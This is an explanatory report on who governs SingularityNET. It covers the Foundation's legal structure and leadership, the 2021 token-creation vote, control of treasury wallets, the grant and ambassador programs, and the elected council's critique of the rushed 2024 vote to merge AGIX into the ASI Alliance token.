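# Who Governs SingularityNET: The Foundation, Its Leaders and Its Token Holders

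## The Foundation, its leaders and what token holders were promised

SingularityNET is a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) on an open network that no single company owns. AGI means AI that can learn and reason across most of the tasks people can do. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded the project in 2017 and still leads it. It runs an online marketplace where developers offer AI services and customers pay for them in cryptocurrency. The SingularityNET Foundation employs the staff and sets the direction. The project continues to release new software. In *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development*, Mitchell (2025) reported the November release of ASI:Chain, a network for autonomous AI programs that was still in development.

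Goertzel presents the way the project is organized as part of its mission. When the Foundation announced a move to Switzerland, he said in a press release that it would help create "a decentralized and democratic paradigm that meets the challenges of the modern world" (Newsfile, *SingularityNET Arrives In Switzerland Counseled By STORM Partners*, 2024). That is more a slogan than an argument, but other SingularityNET documents make the argument. The project's second white paper (SingularityNET, 2019), which explains its plans, held that everyone should share in the benefits of AI and that the network should reward participants who do good. SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, a 2024 report on the project's governance led by elected council members, made the safety case more directly. It argued that AGI will affect all of humanity, so the people it affects need a say in its development,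 particularly when there is so much money to be made by pushing ahead. If that is right, who holds power inside SingularityNET matters for safety.

### How a token vote works

A token is a unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share so that none can alter it unnoticed. SingularityNET's token was first called AGI and later AGIX. Holders could spend it on AI services, sell it on an exchange or vote with it. In 2024 they voted to merge it into FET, the token of another AI company, Fetch.ai, as part of the new Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (the Alliance).

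In a token-weighted vote each token counts once, so a person with a thousand tokens has a thousand votes. The organizer takes a snapshot, a record of every balance at a chosen moment. Someone who buys tokens the next day gets no vote in that ballot, and someone who sells the next day keeps theirs. The organizer also decides which wallets qualify. Many people leave their tokens with an exchange, where they sit in the exchange's wallet, so a rule about exchange wallets can let in or shut out a large block of votes. For the 2024 merger the rule was "one token one vote", with equal weight for AGIX on the Ethereum and Cardano blockchains, according to ASI Alliance's *How do I vote on the proposal?*

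A majority rule sets the share of votes cast that a proposal needs to pass, while a quorum sets how many tokens must take part for the result to count. Suppose 1,000 tokens exist, one investor holds 100 of them, and 900 other people hold one each. If the investor votes yes, 50 of the others vote no, and the remaining 850 don't vote, the proposal gets 100 of 150 votes, about 67%, and passes a 65% threshold. A quorum of 200 tokens would have voided the result because only 150 took part.

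SingularityNET's volunteers warn in the SingularityNET Ambassador Program's *Principles and Assumptions* that "whales", or very large token holders, may dominate token votes. Their program gives a say in its affairs to people who do work for it, whether or not they hold tokens. *Slaying the dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) lists concentrated holdings and low participation among the difficulties of organizations that govern themselves by token.

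In some systems, software can carry out the result of a vote automatically, but the Blueprint lists automatic enforcement of agreements only among the ideas that SingularityNET might try. Without it, someone with the keys or the legal authority has to act on the vote.

### A foundation has no shareholders

The Foundation began in Amsterdam. According to Built on Cardano's *SingularityNET*, an undated third-party guide from the period of the original AGI token, four organizations formed it: the OpenCog Foundation, which builds open-source AI software; Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia; the AI consultancy Novamente; and Vulpem, a blockchain engineering firm. Goertzel leads the OpenCog Foundation and used to be chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, so he had ties to founding organizations as well as to the Foundation itself.

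A company's shareholders can call a meeting, vote out the directors and take a share of the profits. A Dutch foundation, or *stichting*, has neither shareholders nor members. It holds assets for a stated purpose, and a board runs it. Swiss foundations work in much the same way, under a public authority that checks whether the board keeps to the purpose. Nobody can therefore gain control of the SingularityNET Foundation by buying shares, which is some protection against a takeover. But outsiders cannot vote the board out either, unless the foundation's statutes give them that power. *Krypto-Stiftungen* (Müller, 2020), a talk at a Zurich conference on foundation law, gives an imaginary example in which fans of a crypto foundation, unhappy with slow progress, attack its chairman on Twitter and call for a resignation.

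It is unclear how far the move to Switzerland had got in 2024. On February 9, Newsfile carried a press release announcing that SingularityNET "has relocated its foundation" from Amsterdam to Zug, with help from the Swiss advisers STORM Partners. But the Blueprint, which was still being revised after a token vote that April, says the Foundation "is currently undergoing" a restructuring from one country to the other. Both could be true if the Swiss foundation already existed but staff, contracts or assets were still being moved. A press release from the advisers' side is weak evidence that everything had moved, and the council's account, written with Foundation staff, probably deserves more weight. The release also promised a "state-of-the-art governance structure" but did not describe it or name the board, an awkward omission because the board holds the legal power in a foundation.

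The council found that the Foundation had an ordinary internal hierarchy. The Blueprint compares it to other centralized organizations, "with the addition of token holders", and lists its membership as board members, employees, contractors and token holders. "Membership" is a loose term here, because an employee has a contract and a board member has legal duties, but it is much less clear what a token holder has.

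The rules required a vote of token holders only for changes to the allocation of tokens, which needed 65% of the vote. On anything else, the Foundation could call a vote if it thought the matter important enough. The council's chapter on legal structure cites no contract or statute that would let a holder enforce either arrangement in court. It also recommends the "creation of a legal token agreement", which suggests that holders lacked one, although the council admitted that it did not have the legal experience to advise on the Foundation's structure. An AGIX holder's vote is therefore most safely described as a practice that the Foundation had committed itself to, and it is doubtful that it was also a legal right.

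### Goertzel's posts and the spin-offs

As of April 2026, ASI Alliance's *Team* page listed Goertzel as chief executive and chief scientist of SingularityNET and as chief executive of the Alliance. Janet Adams was SingularityNET's chief operating officer and a director on the Alliance's council. Two other SingularityNET figures, Mario Casiraghi and David Lake, posed with Goertzel for the Swiss announcement in 2024. Neither was on the Alliance's page, but it covered only four people from three organizations, so their absence doesn't suggest that they had left.

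Goertzel's other posts are at nonprofits and companies. The table combines the Alliance's page with an older profile, TWIML AI's *Ben Goertzel*, written after he moved to the Seattle area in 2020. He may no longer hold some of the posts that appear only in the older profile.

| Organization | Goertzel's post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SingularityNET | Chief executive and chief scientist | ASI Alliance |
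| The Alliance | Chief executive | ASI Alliance |
| TrueAGI, a spin-off | Leader | ASI Alliance |
| OpenCog Foundation | Leader | ASI Alliance; TWIML AI |
| AGI Society, which runs a yearly AGI conference | Leader | ASI Alliance; TWIML AI |
| Humanity+, a futurist nonprofit | Chair | TWIML AI |
| Rejuve and SingularityDAO, both spin-offs | Chief scientist | TWIML AI |
| Singularity Studio and Xccelerando Media | Chief scientist | TWIML AI |

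The spin-offs are ventures that grew out of SingularityNET, usually with their own tokens. The Blueprint names fourteen: Awakening Health, Cogito, Hypercycle, Jam Galaxy, Mindplex, NuNet, Rejuve.AI, Rejuve.Bio, SingularityDAO, Sophiaverse, TrueAGI, Twin Protocol, Yaya Labs and Zarqa. The Foundation vets them for fit with its mission, then gives them advice and some in-kind help with launching their tokens. Those that still depend on Foundation funding stay within its structure. Once a spin-off becomes independent, no formal legal tie remains and it is free to leave the ecosystem.

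A vote of AGIX holders could not bind an independent spin-off, because the Foundation had no legal authority over it. Goertzel, however, held positions at the spin-offs TrueAGI, Rejuve and SingularityDAO. Founders often hold several positions, and his do not show that he controlled any of these companies, but they do mean he could be on both sides of a deal between SingularityNET and a spin-off.

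The council's Blueprint says the Foundation's strategy rests on its leadership, "particularly Dr. Ben Goertzel", and has mostly consisted of developing his ideas about AGI and finding the money and partners to support them. It says this happens "in a fully centralized manner." The council found no formal requirement for the Foundation to consider what the community wants, and no body that could stop it from replacing its mission of beneficial AGI with maximizing profit. It also observed that Foundation employees did not publicly contradict the Foundation's position during the 2024 merger vote. The council's elected members had opposed the Foundation in that vote, which may have sharpened their criticism. But one of the Blueprint's four main authors worked for the Foundation, and she is unlikely to have let through a plainly false account of how her employer sets strategy.

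### The timetable for sharing power

SingularityNET published its first white paper in 2017 and its second in February 2019. The existing governance was meant to be temporary, and the long-term plan was for the network to become a "decentralized self-organizing cooperative". NuNet, the spin-off that works on decentralized computing, repeats the phrase in its own white paper and adds that the cooperative would have democratic government "when matured".

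According to the summary by Built on Cardano, token holders would take most of the major decisions under the early scheme, while the Foundation would act as steward and manage things from day to day. Holders would also receive a monthly allowance of "benefit votes" to steer rewards towards socially useful tasks, such as research into cures for disease. A user's votes would count only if their reputation on the network stayed above a set level. Every change that users voted for would also need the Foundation's approval, so if the summary is accurate, the Foundation had a veto from the beginning.

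The 2019 paper set a schedule for community voting, which the Blueprint reproduces. In years 1 and 2 the community would vote on minor changes, which would need 51% to pass. In years 3 and 4 it would vote on major changes, also at 51%. From year 5 a major change would need 65%. This account describes one vote per token and does not mention the reputation test. It also mentions no quorum, so on these terms a small turnout could decide a major change.

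Counting from the paper's publication, year 5 began in February 2023. By the merger vote in April 2024, token holders should therefore have reached the last stage of the timetable and had a say on every major change. Raising the approval threshold to 65% gave them some protection, because holders of a little over a third of the votes cast could now block a proposal, where before they would have needed almost half. It also made change harder for everyone, including any holders who wanted to take powers away from the Foundation.

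The timetable covered which questions holders could vote on, but not who would put those questions to them. According to the Blueprint, only the Foundation could start a vote, carry it out, and choose the snapshot, the eligible wallets and the type of ballot. These choices can affect the result. People can buy tokens in order to vote unless the snapshot is dated before the vote is announced, and a yes-or-no ballot gives voters no way to show that they like the general idea but want different terms. In practice, the council wrote, proposals came to holders "for an up/down vote only". It wanted proposals from outside the Foundation to reach the ballot, and suggested ranked voting with room for counter-proposals.

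A token holder who disliked the Foundation's strategy could only wait for the Foundation to put something to a vote and then vote against it. The council concluded that "community input is different from community rights." There is some case for the Foundation's control of the agenda. The council's own definition of decentralization includes both wider participation in decisions and decisions that still work, and the council conceded that consulting the whole community before a merger may be impractical. A veto over major changes is also worth having, even for holders who cannot draft the proposals.

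### A decentralized network can have centralized management

SingularityNET's technology can be decentralized while its organization is centralized, and it is easy to mistake evidence about the technology for evidence about the organization. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) describes a market in which developers list their services in a blockchain registry, an escrow system holds the customer's payment, and AI services can call on and pay one another without human involvement. The AI models run off-chain, on ordinary computers, while the blockchain handles discovery, payment and reputation. Such a market could have thousands of independent sellers without giving any of them a say in what the Foundation does with its staff.

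Mafrur writes that AGIX holders vote, but the Foundation has oversight and leads both strategic initiatives and community funding. This is consistent with what the council found from the inside. Mafrur's main criticism of AI tokens is that many projects rely heavily on off-chain computing and look like conventional AI services with a token added. That criticism does not establish who is in charge, since off-chain models can belong to many different people.

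Even the technical side was less decentralized than designed. When Built on Cardano wrote its guide, the marketplace used a centralized copy of its registry because reading the one on Ethereum was slow and expensive. A faster blockchain can fix that kind of problem, but the council members wrote in the Blueprint that neither open-source code nor a decentralized blockchain was "any kind of substitute" for including the people whom AGI will affect.

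## The 2021 vote to create new tokens, and who controls the money

In early February 2021, holders of the AGI token voted on Phase Two, the Foundation's plan to expand from the Ethereum blockchain to a rival, Cardano, and create one billion new tokens. Most of the new tokens would go to the Foundation and grants for AI projects, so holders were also voting on how SingularityNET would fund itself for years to come.

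The move to Cardano was under way before anyone voted on it. According to CryptoSlate's *SingularityNET migrating a portion of its network to Cardano from Ethereum*, the Foundation announced in October 2020 that it was working with IOHK, the company behind Cardano, to transfer a large part of the network within weeks. It blamed Ethereum's rising fees, congestion and uncertain upgrade plans. After the vote, CryptoSlate's *Ben Goertzel’s SingularityNET begins second phase of migration from Ethereum to Cardano* (2021) reported that Goertzel nevertheless said the decision to migrate had been left to the community. Holders could still have refused, but that would have meant rejecting a partnership that both sides had already made public.

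AMBCrypto's *SingularityNET initiates Phase 2 of migration to Cardano* lists four parts of the proposal: the shift to Cardano, "layer 2" networks to carry extra traffic on top of the main blockchain, the new tokens, and further steps toward decentralized governance. Holders voted on all four together, so anyone who wanted Cardano's lower fees had to accept a doubling of the token supply. The doubling affected votes as well as prices, because a person with 10 million of the original billion tokens held 1% of the supply and would hold 0.5% once all the new tokens were released.

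Voting lasted four days, with 187,794,269 votes in favor and about 20 million against. The majority of roughly 90% would have cleared any of the thresholds in the 2019 white paper. AMBCrypto described the yes votes as "members", but they were tokens.

Neither AMBCrypto nor CryptoSlate reported how many wallets the votes came from. AGI had a maximum supply of one billion, so about 21% of all tokens were used to vote, and about 19% were used to vote yes. Both shares would be higher if they excluded any tokens that were not yet in circulation or sat in wallets that didn't qualify. IOHK called the vote the "largest democratic exercise in the history of decentralized AI", which is hard to judge without a count of voters. SingularityNET's Blueprint warned in 2024 that the Foundation held so many tokens that it could control the result of a vote. The 2021 totals don't separate the Foundation's votes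 from anyone else's, so the 90% yes vote may or may not reflect broad support.

### How fast the new tokens would arrive

Goertzel said that it would take 91 years to issue all the new tokens. The first monthly release would be 15 million tokens, and each later one would be 1.5% smaller than the last. These releases add up to a billion tokens, because 15 million divided by 0.015 is one billion. The monthly release would take roughly 91 years to shrink to a single token, but half of the billion would be issued in the first four years and 90% in the first thirteen. Holders who took "91 years" to mean a slow release would have underestimated how quickly the plan diluted their holdings.

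The Foundation carried out the result itself. Goertzel had said at the time of the vote that the Ethereum tokens would not be replaced, but their program allowed no more than one billion. SingularityNET therefore announced that it would retire AGI and give every holder the same number of AGIX, based on balances on May 28, 2021. The swap did not reduce anyone's share of the supply, although people with tokens on exchanges other than Binance and KuCoin had to move them to their own wallets first. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, would then unlock the new Cardano tokens on schedule, but people would decide how to spend them.

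### Who received what

The table applies the percentages in the Blueprint to a release of one million tokens.

| Recipient | Share | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 50% | 500,000 |
| Deep Funding, the grants program | 30% | 300,000 |
| Liquidity, to support trading | 5% | 50,000 |
| Loyalty rewards | 5% | 50,000 |
| Reputation | 3% | 30,000 |
| Staking rewards, for holders who lock up tokens | 3% | 30,000 |
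| SophiaDAO, a project around the robot Sophia | 2.5% | 25,000 |
| Supervisory Council | 1.5% | 15,000 |

The council passes a third of its share, 5,000 tokens in this example, to the Ambassador Program. The Foundation therefore gets a hundred times as much as the program. Over the whole schedule, the Foundation would receive 500 million tokens, a quarter of the eventual supply of two billion.

### Binding or advisory?

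The Blueprint says the Foundation proposed this allocation and the community ratified it in a "nonbinding" vote. It also calls voting on the allocation "advisory only". Yet changes to the allocation needed 65% of the vote, which is an odd requirement for an advisory vote.

Both statements can be true if the Foundation had committed to the 65% rule but holders could not enforce it. Alternatively, the rule may have come in with Phase Two and may cover only later changes, in which case the original vote was advisory. The first explanation fits better, because the council members were still describing the vote as advisory in 2024.

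When SingularityNET announced the token swap, it told holders that it was "delivering on our promise" and called Phase Two "community-led". The second description overstates the holders' role, since the Foundation had written the plan and picked Cardano beforehand. Holders voted the way the Foundation wanted in 2021, so the vote can't show whether they had the power to stop the plan.

### The Foundation held the keys

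An allocation determines which wallet the tokens go into, but someone still has to approve each payment out of it. SingularityNET used multisig wallets, which release money only when several named people sign, perhaps three out of five. This protects well against a thief or a careless employee, but it divides power between organizations only if the signers come from different ones.

The Blueprint records that the Foundation signed on the multisig wallets and reviewed individual expenses for Deep Funding, the Supervisory Council and the liquidity, loyalty and reputation funds. The Foundation's finance department held keys to all the wallets, including the Ambassadors'. The council judged that the Foundation could block many programs' payments immediately and cut off almost any program within a quarter. The programs could not vote with the tokens allocated to them, so they could not use their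 treasuries to oppose the Foundation in a token vote.

The white paper had provided for the community to take over these wallets, and the Foundation said it wanted to hand over those meant for community use. The council accepted there were reasons for caution. Signers have to be available every month and may be personally liable for what they approve. A community that controls a treasury can also vote to divide the money among its members, and it may pay for poor work even if it acts honestly. By 2024 the Foundation had written down its payment procedures, and the council thought this would make a handover possible.

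The first experiment on the council's list was to give each program its own wallet, with software limiting how much it could withdraw each month or quarter. That looks like a sensible compromise, because it would cap the losses from a bad decision without requiring the Foundation to approve every invoice.

The chief executive and chief financial officer used to set the budget for the Foundation's own half of the tokens, based on the token price and the state of the market. From 2023, a group of twelve managers, all from inside the Foundation, approved it together.

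### Deep Funding

Deep Funding opened in mid-2022 and is the largest fund the community has any say over. According to its manual, any person, team or organization whose project fits SingularityNET's goals can apply while a round is open, and unsuccessful applicants can reapply in the next.

According to the Blueprint's 2024 description, two managers on Foundation contracts set the total budget and split it into pools. The Foundation wrote, or chose outsiders to write, the requests for proposals, which define the problems applicants should solve. Community members in a "Review Circle" removed ineligible applications, and voters chose among the rest. Other circles checked whether the winners had met their milestones, and the Foundation then released the money. When the Foundation announced a new operations manager, it likewise presented Deep Funding as both its own and the community's, welcoming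 the manager "to the SingularityNET team" and calling Deep Funding "our community-driven initiative" (SingularityNET, 2023).

Voters rated projects on a scale, and Deep Funding counted their votes using a form of quadratic voting. In the usual token version, a voter's weight is the square root of their holdings, so 10,000 tokens give 100 votes and 100 tokens give 10. A holder could cheat by spreading 10,000 tokens over a hundred wallets, which would give 1,000 votes. Deep Funding also adjusted each vote by a reputation score, which a contractor, Photrek, calculated from past activity on the voting platform. This rewards commitment, but the council worried that regular participants could use their extra weight to back their own proposals and gain still more.

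Few people voted. The Blueprint counts about 100 wallets and suggests that most belonged to competing teams. A Deep Funding results sheet lists one project with 34 votes (66.7%) and another with 36 (70.6%). If those percentages are shares of the people voting, only 51 people voted. With so few voters, a few friendly teams could have strongly influenced which projects won that round's grants of up to $50,000.

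The program has continued since the 2024 token merger. In early 2025, IT Brief UK reported awards of over $1 million to 16 projects, from a call that had offered $1.25 million for work on 14 problems. ASI Alliance's *About the Grants category* lists Deep Funding among the grant programs that the Alliance's member organizations manage themselves, so SingularityNET appears to have kept it after the merger. The program was renamed Deep Projects in March 2026. Its current rules still give the community the final decision on which proposals get grants, though in the system the council described, the Foundation had already decided how much to spend and on which problems.

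### The Ambassador Program

Active token holders set up the Ambassador Program in 2022 to promote SingularityNET and build its community. Anyone can join. A member who has taken part for at least 12 hours and put 6 hours into completed tasks can become a Core Contributor. Core Contributors can make proposals and vote on rules and funding, with one vote each.

Workgroups draw up quarterly budgets, and the Core Contributors approve them by consent. Under the SingularityNET Ambassador Program's guidance, members don't need to like every detail of a budget, only to believe that it is "safe to try". Anyone who withholds consent should explain what harm the budget would do. The system keeps large token holders from taking over, but the Blueprint points out that counting hours favors people with plenty of free time, and that a fixed budget gives existing members a reason to keep newcomers out.

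The Blueprint is unclear about who controls the Ambassadors' money. It says in one place that the Ambassadors do not control their wallet, and in another that they have a separate wallet and manage a quarterly allowance themselves. Most likely, the Foundation controls the larger wallet that the allowance comes from, and the Ambassadors decide how to spend the allowance once it arrives, which lets them run their own affairs for about three months at a time.

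The SingularityNET Ambassador Program's *How rewards are distributed* put the Ambassadors' allowance at 48,086 AGIX a month in the first quarter of 2025, still a third of the Supervisory Council's allocation. The 2021 formula was therefore still in use after the vote to merge AGIX into another token. If the Ambassadors' share was still 0.5%, the full monthly release was about 9.6 million tokens, of which the Foundation would have received 4.8 million. On the published schedule, releases would take about two and a half years to fall to that level, which suggests they began in the second half of 2022, not soon after the 2021 vote.

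Workgroup tasks tended to pay $10 to $20 an hour. The Treasury Guild, the Ambassadors' finance team, was still planning in AGIX around the end of 2025, when it estimated in a proposal that its own work for a quarter would cost 9,178 tokens.

### Audits and financial reports

The Foundation published a financial report each year, sometimes late, and a quarterly update on its activities. The Blueprint states that the Foundation was not required to have an outside audit, and that neither the Foundation nor anyone else audited Deep Funding or the Ambassadors. Another chapter mentions that "only financial audits are made", without naming an auditor. This may refer to internal checks or to audits the Foundation chose to commission, but token holders had no assurance that an independent accountant would examine the accounts.

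Public blockchains fill part of the gap because anyone can see tokens leave a wallet, but the transfer alone doesn't show what the tokens paid for or whether the work was any good. Deep Funding required grant winners to report their progress before they received further payments. The Ambassadors also attached a description of the work to each payment and displayed these records on a public dashboard. In late 2025 the Treasury Guild was still checking the records and publishing a list of contributions, but its members were insiders checking their own program, which received 0.5% of the tokens. The council described nothing as detailed for the Foundation's half.

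## The elected Supervisory Council and the 2024 vote to merge tokens

In 2023, SingularityNET's community elected a Supervisory Council, which served for seven months. During that time, the Foundation asked token holders to merge AGIX into another project's token. The council publicly disagreed with the Foundation's position, but the merger went ahead.

According to the Blueprint, SingularityNET's earlier elected councils each had different responsibilities. In spring 2023, SingularityNET asked the community what the next council should do, how long it should serve, what its members should earn and how the election should work (SingularityNET, 2023). David Orban and Penny Wong, members of the existing council, answered questions about the plans online. The consultation gave the community some influence over the new council, but it also suggests that the new members would inherit few settled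 powers.

Fewer than 100 people voted. The winners included Grace Rachmany and Daniel Ospina from RnDAO, a group that studies decentralized organizations. At their first meeting, the new council members realized that they "had no idea why the voters had voted for us." The council then chose a temporary Task Force to help it, and the Foundation hired a program lead to work with the council members as the community's representatives.

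SingularityNET's Supervisory Council had a mandate to write a plan for decentralization, called the Blueprint, and to "provide suggestions" on how SingularityNET might supervise the balance between speed and safety. The Foundation did not have to follow the plan or the suggestions. Supervisory boards in many European companies can dismiss the managers, but the council had no comparable power.

### How far to trust the Blueprint

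Rachmany and Ospina wrote most of the Blueprint with Elizabeth Cusma of the Task Force and Esther Galfalvi, a Foundation employee. These four decided which feedback to accept. Of the fourteen other contributors, nine belonged to the Ambassador Program and two worked for the Foundation, with one person counted in both groups. Many of the people who shaped the document therefore stood to gain if power moved from the Foundation to the community. Large token holders might have defended the existing voting system, but nobody took part specifically as a large holder.

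The prologue contains some of the harshest criticism, including the charge that SingularityNET spends "almost nothing" on ethics and safety. The council members wrote the prologue in their own name, so Galfalvi's part in the Blueprint doesn't show that she agreed with it. The chapters on procedure deserve more trust because the public record of the merger supports much of their content.

The document presents each section as "preliminary findings", and it was revised unevenly. In one chapter token holders have yet to decide on the merger, and in another they have already approved it. One of the council's main complaints, about a constitution that voters had not seen, appears in a passage written before the result was known.

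### Eight days from announcement to ballot

The Foundation negotiated in private with Fetch.ai, which develops autonomous AI programs, and Ocean Protocol, a project for sharing and selling data. Fetch.ai announced the deal on March 27, 2024, in *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024). By then the three projects had fixed the exchange rates, using token supplies and market values from March 25, and had named the leaders of the Alliance's governing council. They still needed approval from their communities.

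The plan was to consult those communities for 14 days and hold the votes between April 2 and April 16, according to The Block's *Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol tokens surge amid proposed merger plans*. April 2 was six days after the announcement, so the consultation was either cut short or continued during the voting, when it was too late to change the proposal.

AGIX holders could vote on both Ethereum and Cardano from April 4, according to CoinGape's *Voting For SingularityNET, Fetch AI, & Ocean Protocol Token Merger Goes Live*. They had eight days to study the plan before voting opened and another twelve before it closed. Coinlive gave the deadline as noon UTC on April 16, and the Alliance declared the merger approved the same day.

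SingularityNET's token holders had to approve the merger by a supermajority, according to *Three-Body Problem* (2024), an analysis the law firm Mayer Brown published two days after the result. This fits the 65% rule that the council described for large strategic decisions. The margin is much less clear. The official announcement, *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), mentioned "majority approval from each community" but gave no AGIX vote totals, turnout or number of wallets, and neither did Mayer Brown.

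If the Foundation applied its own rule, at least 65% of the AGIX votes cast were in favor. As in 2021, that share could reflect broad support or the votes of a few very large holders, including the Foundation. Midway through the voting period, people at a Deep Funding meeting were asking how many wallets could vote and how many had.

### Fetch.ai held three votes and Ocean held none

Fetch.ai published much fuller results. Its token holders first approved turning FET into the shared token, with 99.81% in favor, according to Valopers' *ASI-01* (2024), a page from a site that tracks votes on Fetch.ai's blockchain. From April 8 to 13 they voted separately on each partner, admitting AGIX with 99.55% in favor (Valopers' *ASI-02*, 2024) and OCEAN with 99.75% (Valopers' *ASI-03*, 2024). FET holders could therefore have accepted one partner and refused the other, while AGIX holders had to accept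 or reject the whole deal.

The near-unanimous result is weaker evidence of holders' support than it appears. Only staked FET could vote, meaning tokens locked up by their owners with a validator, one of the operators that keep the blockchain running. Fetch.ai's voter guide, *Participating in Upcoming Governance Proposal*, explained that a holder who did nothing would automatically vote the same way as their validator. A large holding could therefore count as a yes even if its owner did not know about the merger.

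The turnout also includes tokens that others voted on their holders' behalf. The vote on AGIX drew about 241.9 million FET, or 43.79% of the eligible tokens, and cleared its 40% quorum by roughly 21 million tokens. These figures imply that about 552 million tokens were eligible, less than half of all FET. The vote might well have failed if only holders who voted themselves had been counted, although the totals don't show how many did.

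Fetch.ai had promised in its announcement that "all three companies" would put proposals to their communities, but OCEAN holders never voted. Mayer Brown, which put "approve" in quotation marks, wrote that Ocean had been able to approve the deal without asking them. The approval announcement names only the Fetch.ai and SingularityNET communities as voters. In the vote on OCEAN, FET holders chose whether to let the token into the merger.

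According to a post on the crypto exchange Binance, OCEAN holders didn't need to vote because Ocean had given up all control over the creation of new OCEAN tokens. That might explain why nobody had to approve a change to OCEAN's supply, but not why holders had no say in whether their project should join an alliance. After Ocean had left the Alliance, a proposal to Fetch.ai's community, listed by Polkachu, argued that Ocean's side needed no say over tokens reserved for OCEAN holders because Ocean had never held a governance vote.

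### What AGIX holders received

Each AGIX converted into 0.433350 of the new token and each OCEAN into 0.433226, while FET converted one for one. A person with 1,000 AGIX therefore received 433.35 FET, worth about $1,222 at the starting price of $2.82 reported by The Block. The 1,000 AGIX had been worth the same amount at the market values used to set the rate, so receiving fewer tokens did not in itself mean losing money.

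The merger changed how many votes each community had. The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance planned a total supply of 2.63055 billion tokens, according to its *How will this transaction work?*. Fetch.ai's announcement set aside 867 million for AGIX holders and 611 million for OCEAN holders, leaving the rest for FET holders.

| Original token | New tokens | Share of planned supply |
|---|---|---|
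| FET | about 1,153 million | 43.8% |
| AGIX | 867 million | 33.0% |
| OCEAN | 611 million | 23.2% |

The AGIX figure of about 867 million assumes that all two billion AGIX tokens would eventually exist and convert at a rate of 0.43335. Former AGIX holders could therefore own at most about a third of the planned supply. Their share of the votes in any one ballot could be higher if holders from the other projects did not vote. It could also be lower, especially because Phase Two was due to release many AGIX tokens only years later.

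Someone who held 1% of all AGIX would have 0.33% of the merged supply. The Foundation's 500 million tokens from Phase Two would become about 217 million, or 8.2% of the new total. All other AGIX holders together would then have at most about a quarter.

Any two of the three communities together had a majority, but none had one alone. The Alliance planned to require a simple majority of token holders and two-thirds of its governing council for major decisions, such as admitting a new project or creating more tokens. Former AGIX holders could no longer block a major change on their own, because the other two communities could outvote them. In exchange, they gained a say over a token that Fetch.ai and Ocean would also use.

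Mayer Brown noticed that each of the three foundations would also have to ratify the Alliance's decisions separately, but the merger would abolish the tokens that their communities had used to vote. The lawyers found no explanation in the plan of how SingularityNET would consult its own holders once nobody could tell them apart from Fetch.ai's.

Holders who had voted no had little choice but to convert their AGIX or sell it. They could keep it, and the exchange rate had no deadline, but Mayer Brown expected AGIX to have no value until holders converted it. Conversion opened on July 1, according to *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Unveil Token with Migration dApp Tools Now Live* (2024).

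### The argument over how the vote was run

The council complained mainly about timing. It said the Foundation had negotiated the merger, announced it and launched the vote without ever giving the community a chance to improve the proposal. By the time token holders saw it, the people who wrote it were already committed to it and to one another.

The council also objected that the Alliance's constitution, which would govern the merged organization, was being written in private. It expected the Alliance to release the text only after the result, "pre-ratified by the vote". If that happened, holders approved rules they could not read. By April 18, Mayer Brown had cited an Alliance "Vision Paper" that set out the planned voting rules, so at least an outline was public within two days of the result. It is unclear whether holders could read that paper before they voted.

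Finally, the Supervisory Council feared that the merger would concentrate power, which it considered a threat to safe and ethical AI. Some community members worried that the new token holders would have different aims. The vote shares partly support this worry, since people who had never chosen to join SingularityNET would hold at least two-thirds of the planned supply. But three separate projects would share the token, and none of their communities could control it alone. The governing council is a stronger reason to worry, because the projects' founders and executives would sit on it and could block the major decisions that needed its approval.

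Some community members complained more bluntly at a Deep Funding listening session on April 11. DF Focus Group (2024), the notes from that session, lists "None" under positive feelings. Several people said the process felt rushed, or that the merger was already a "done deal". One called it "decentralisation theatre". Another said, "Even if I vote no, I'm just legitimising the process." Someone else wanted an option to abstain, which Fetch.ai's voters had.

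The participants in the session were probably not representative of token holders. The notes don't record how many people attended, and one participant remarked that nobody there was "Agix-rich". Opinion was also more mixed than the heading suggests. One person supported the merger but disliked how it had come about, and another saw it as a chance to stop companies like Microsoft from dominating AI. A third said SingularityNET had a corporate structure, so members shouldn't expect to be informed.

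Participants also criticized the council. One said it "didn't have a mandate" to publish a joint statement with the Foundation about the Alliance. This is a fair point, since fewer than 100 people had elected the council, and its job was to write a plan. But no other elected body was in a position to question the Foundation in public, and it would have been odd for a council concerned with decentralization to stay silent about the merger. According to the session's notes, the joint statement promised further discussions with the community about decentralization. A participant asked when these would happen, and why a decentralized community was waiting for the Foundation to tell it.

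The Foundation's case for the merger rested on scale. Goertzel said that it "strengthens our ability to challenge Big Tech's bid for control over AI." Fetch.ai argued in its announcement that competing would take immense resources and that the projects had complementary skills. It also promised that each foundation would keep its leadership, staff and treasury. That partly answers the fear of concentrated power, because the Foundation would not disappear into a larger company. But it also let the people who had negotiated the merger keep their positions, while AGIX holders lost their separate vote.

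There was a good reason to keep the talks private. The exchange rates depended on market values, and all three tokens rose when the news came out. If the projects had consulted thousands of people beforehand, traders could have bought whichever token they expected to benefit, distorting the rates. Even the council conceded that consultation at that stage might be impractical. Managers of ordinary companies also often negotiate mergers in secret, then ask shareholders to approve or reject them.

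This defense does not apply after the deal became public on March 27 with the rates fixed. Secrecy no longer protected anything, so the projects could have published the constitution and allowed a month or two for debate. People at the Deep Funding session suggested splitting the decision into stages, so that the community could help shape the merger before voting on it. A long delay would have carried some risk, because prices could have moved far from the fixed rates and either side might have lost interest. But the rates did not depend on how the Alliance would be governed, so the community could have debated the constitution without reopening them.

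Shareholders usually receive detailed terms before they vote, and directors owe them legal duties. Mayer Brown warned that token holders are unlikely to get the same protection, and that the people running the Alliance would have no fiduciary duty to put holders' interests first. A holder who thought the deal was bad could sell while prices were high, but selling gave them no influence over SingularityNET.

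### After the council's term

The council had no procedure for handing over its work. Its members, who had dissented in public, also wondered how SingularityNET would treat them if they applied for other positions. They recommended that SingularityNET formally provide for dissent, for example by paying to publish minority opinions on important questions.

The Blueprint's main proposal was a citizens' assembly, in which people from different parts of the community would meet, hear evidence and work out a strategy. It also proposed that SingularityNET concentrate on AI safety, security and ethics in 2024 and 2025, and that the community review this focus in mid-2025. To carry out the rest of the Blueprint, the community would pick the two or three areas that most needed reform, and teams would compete for funding to work on them.

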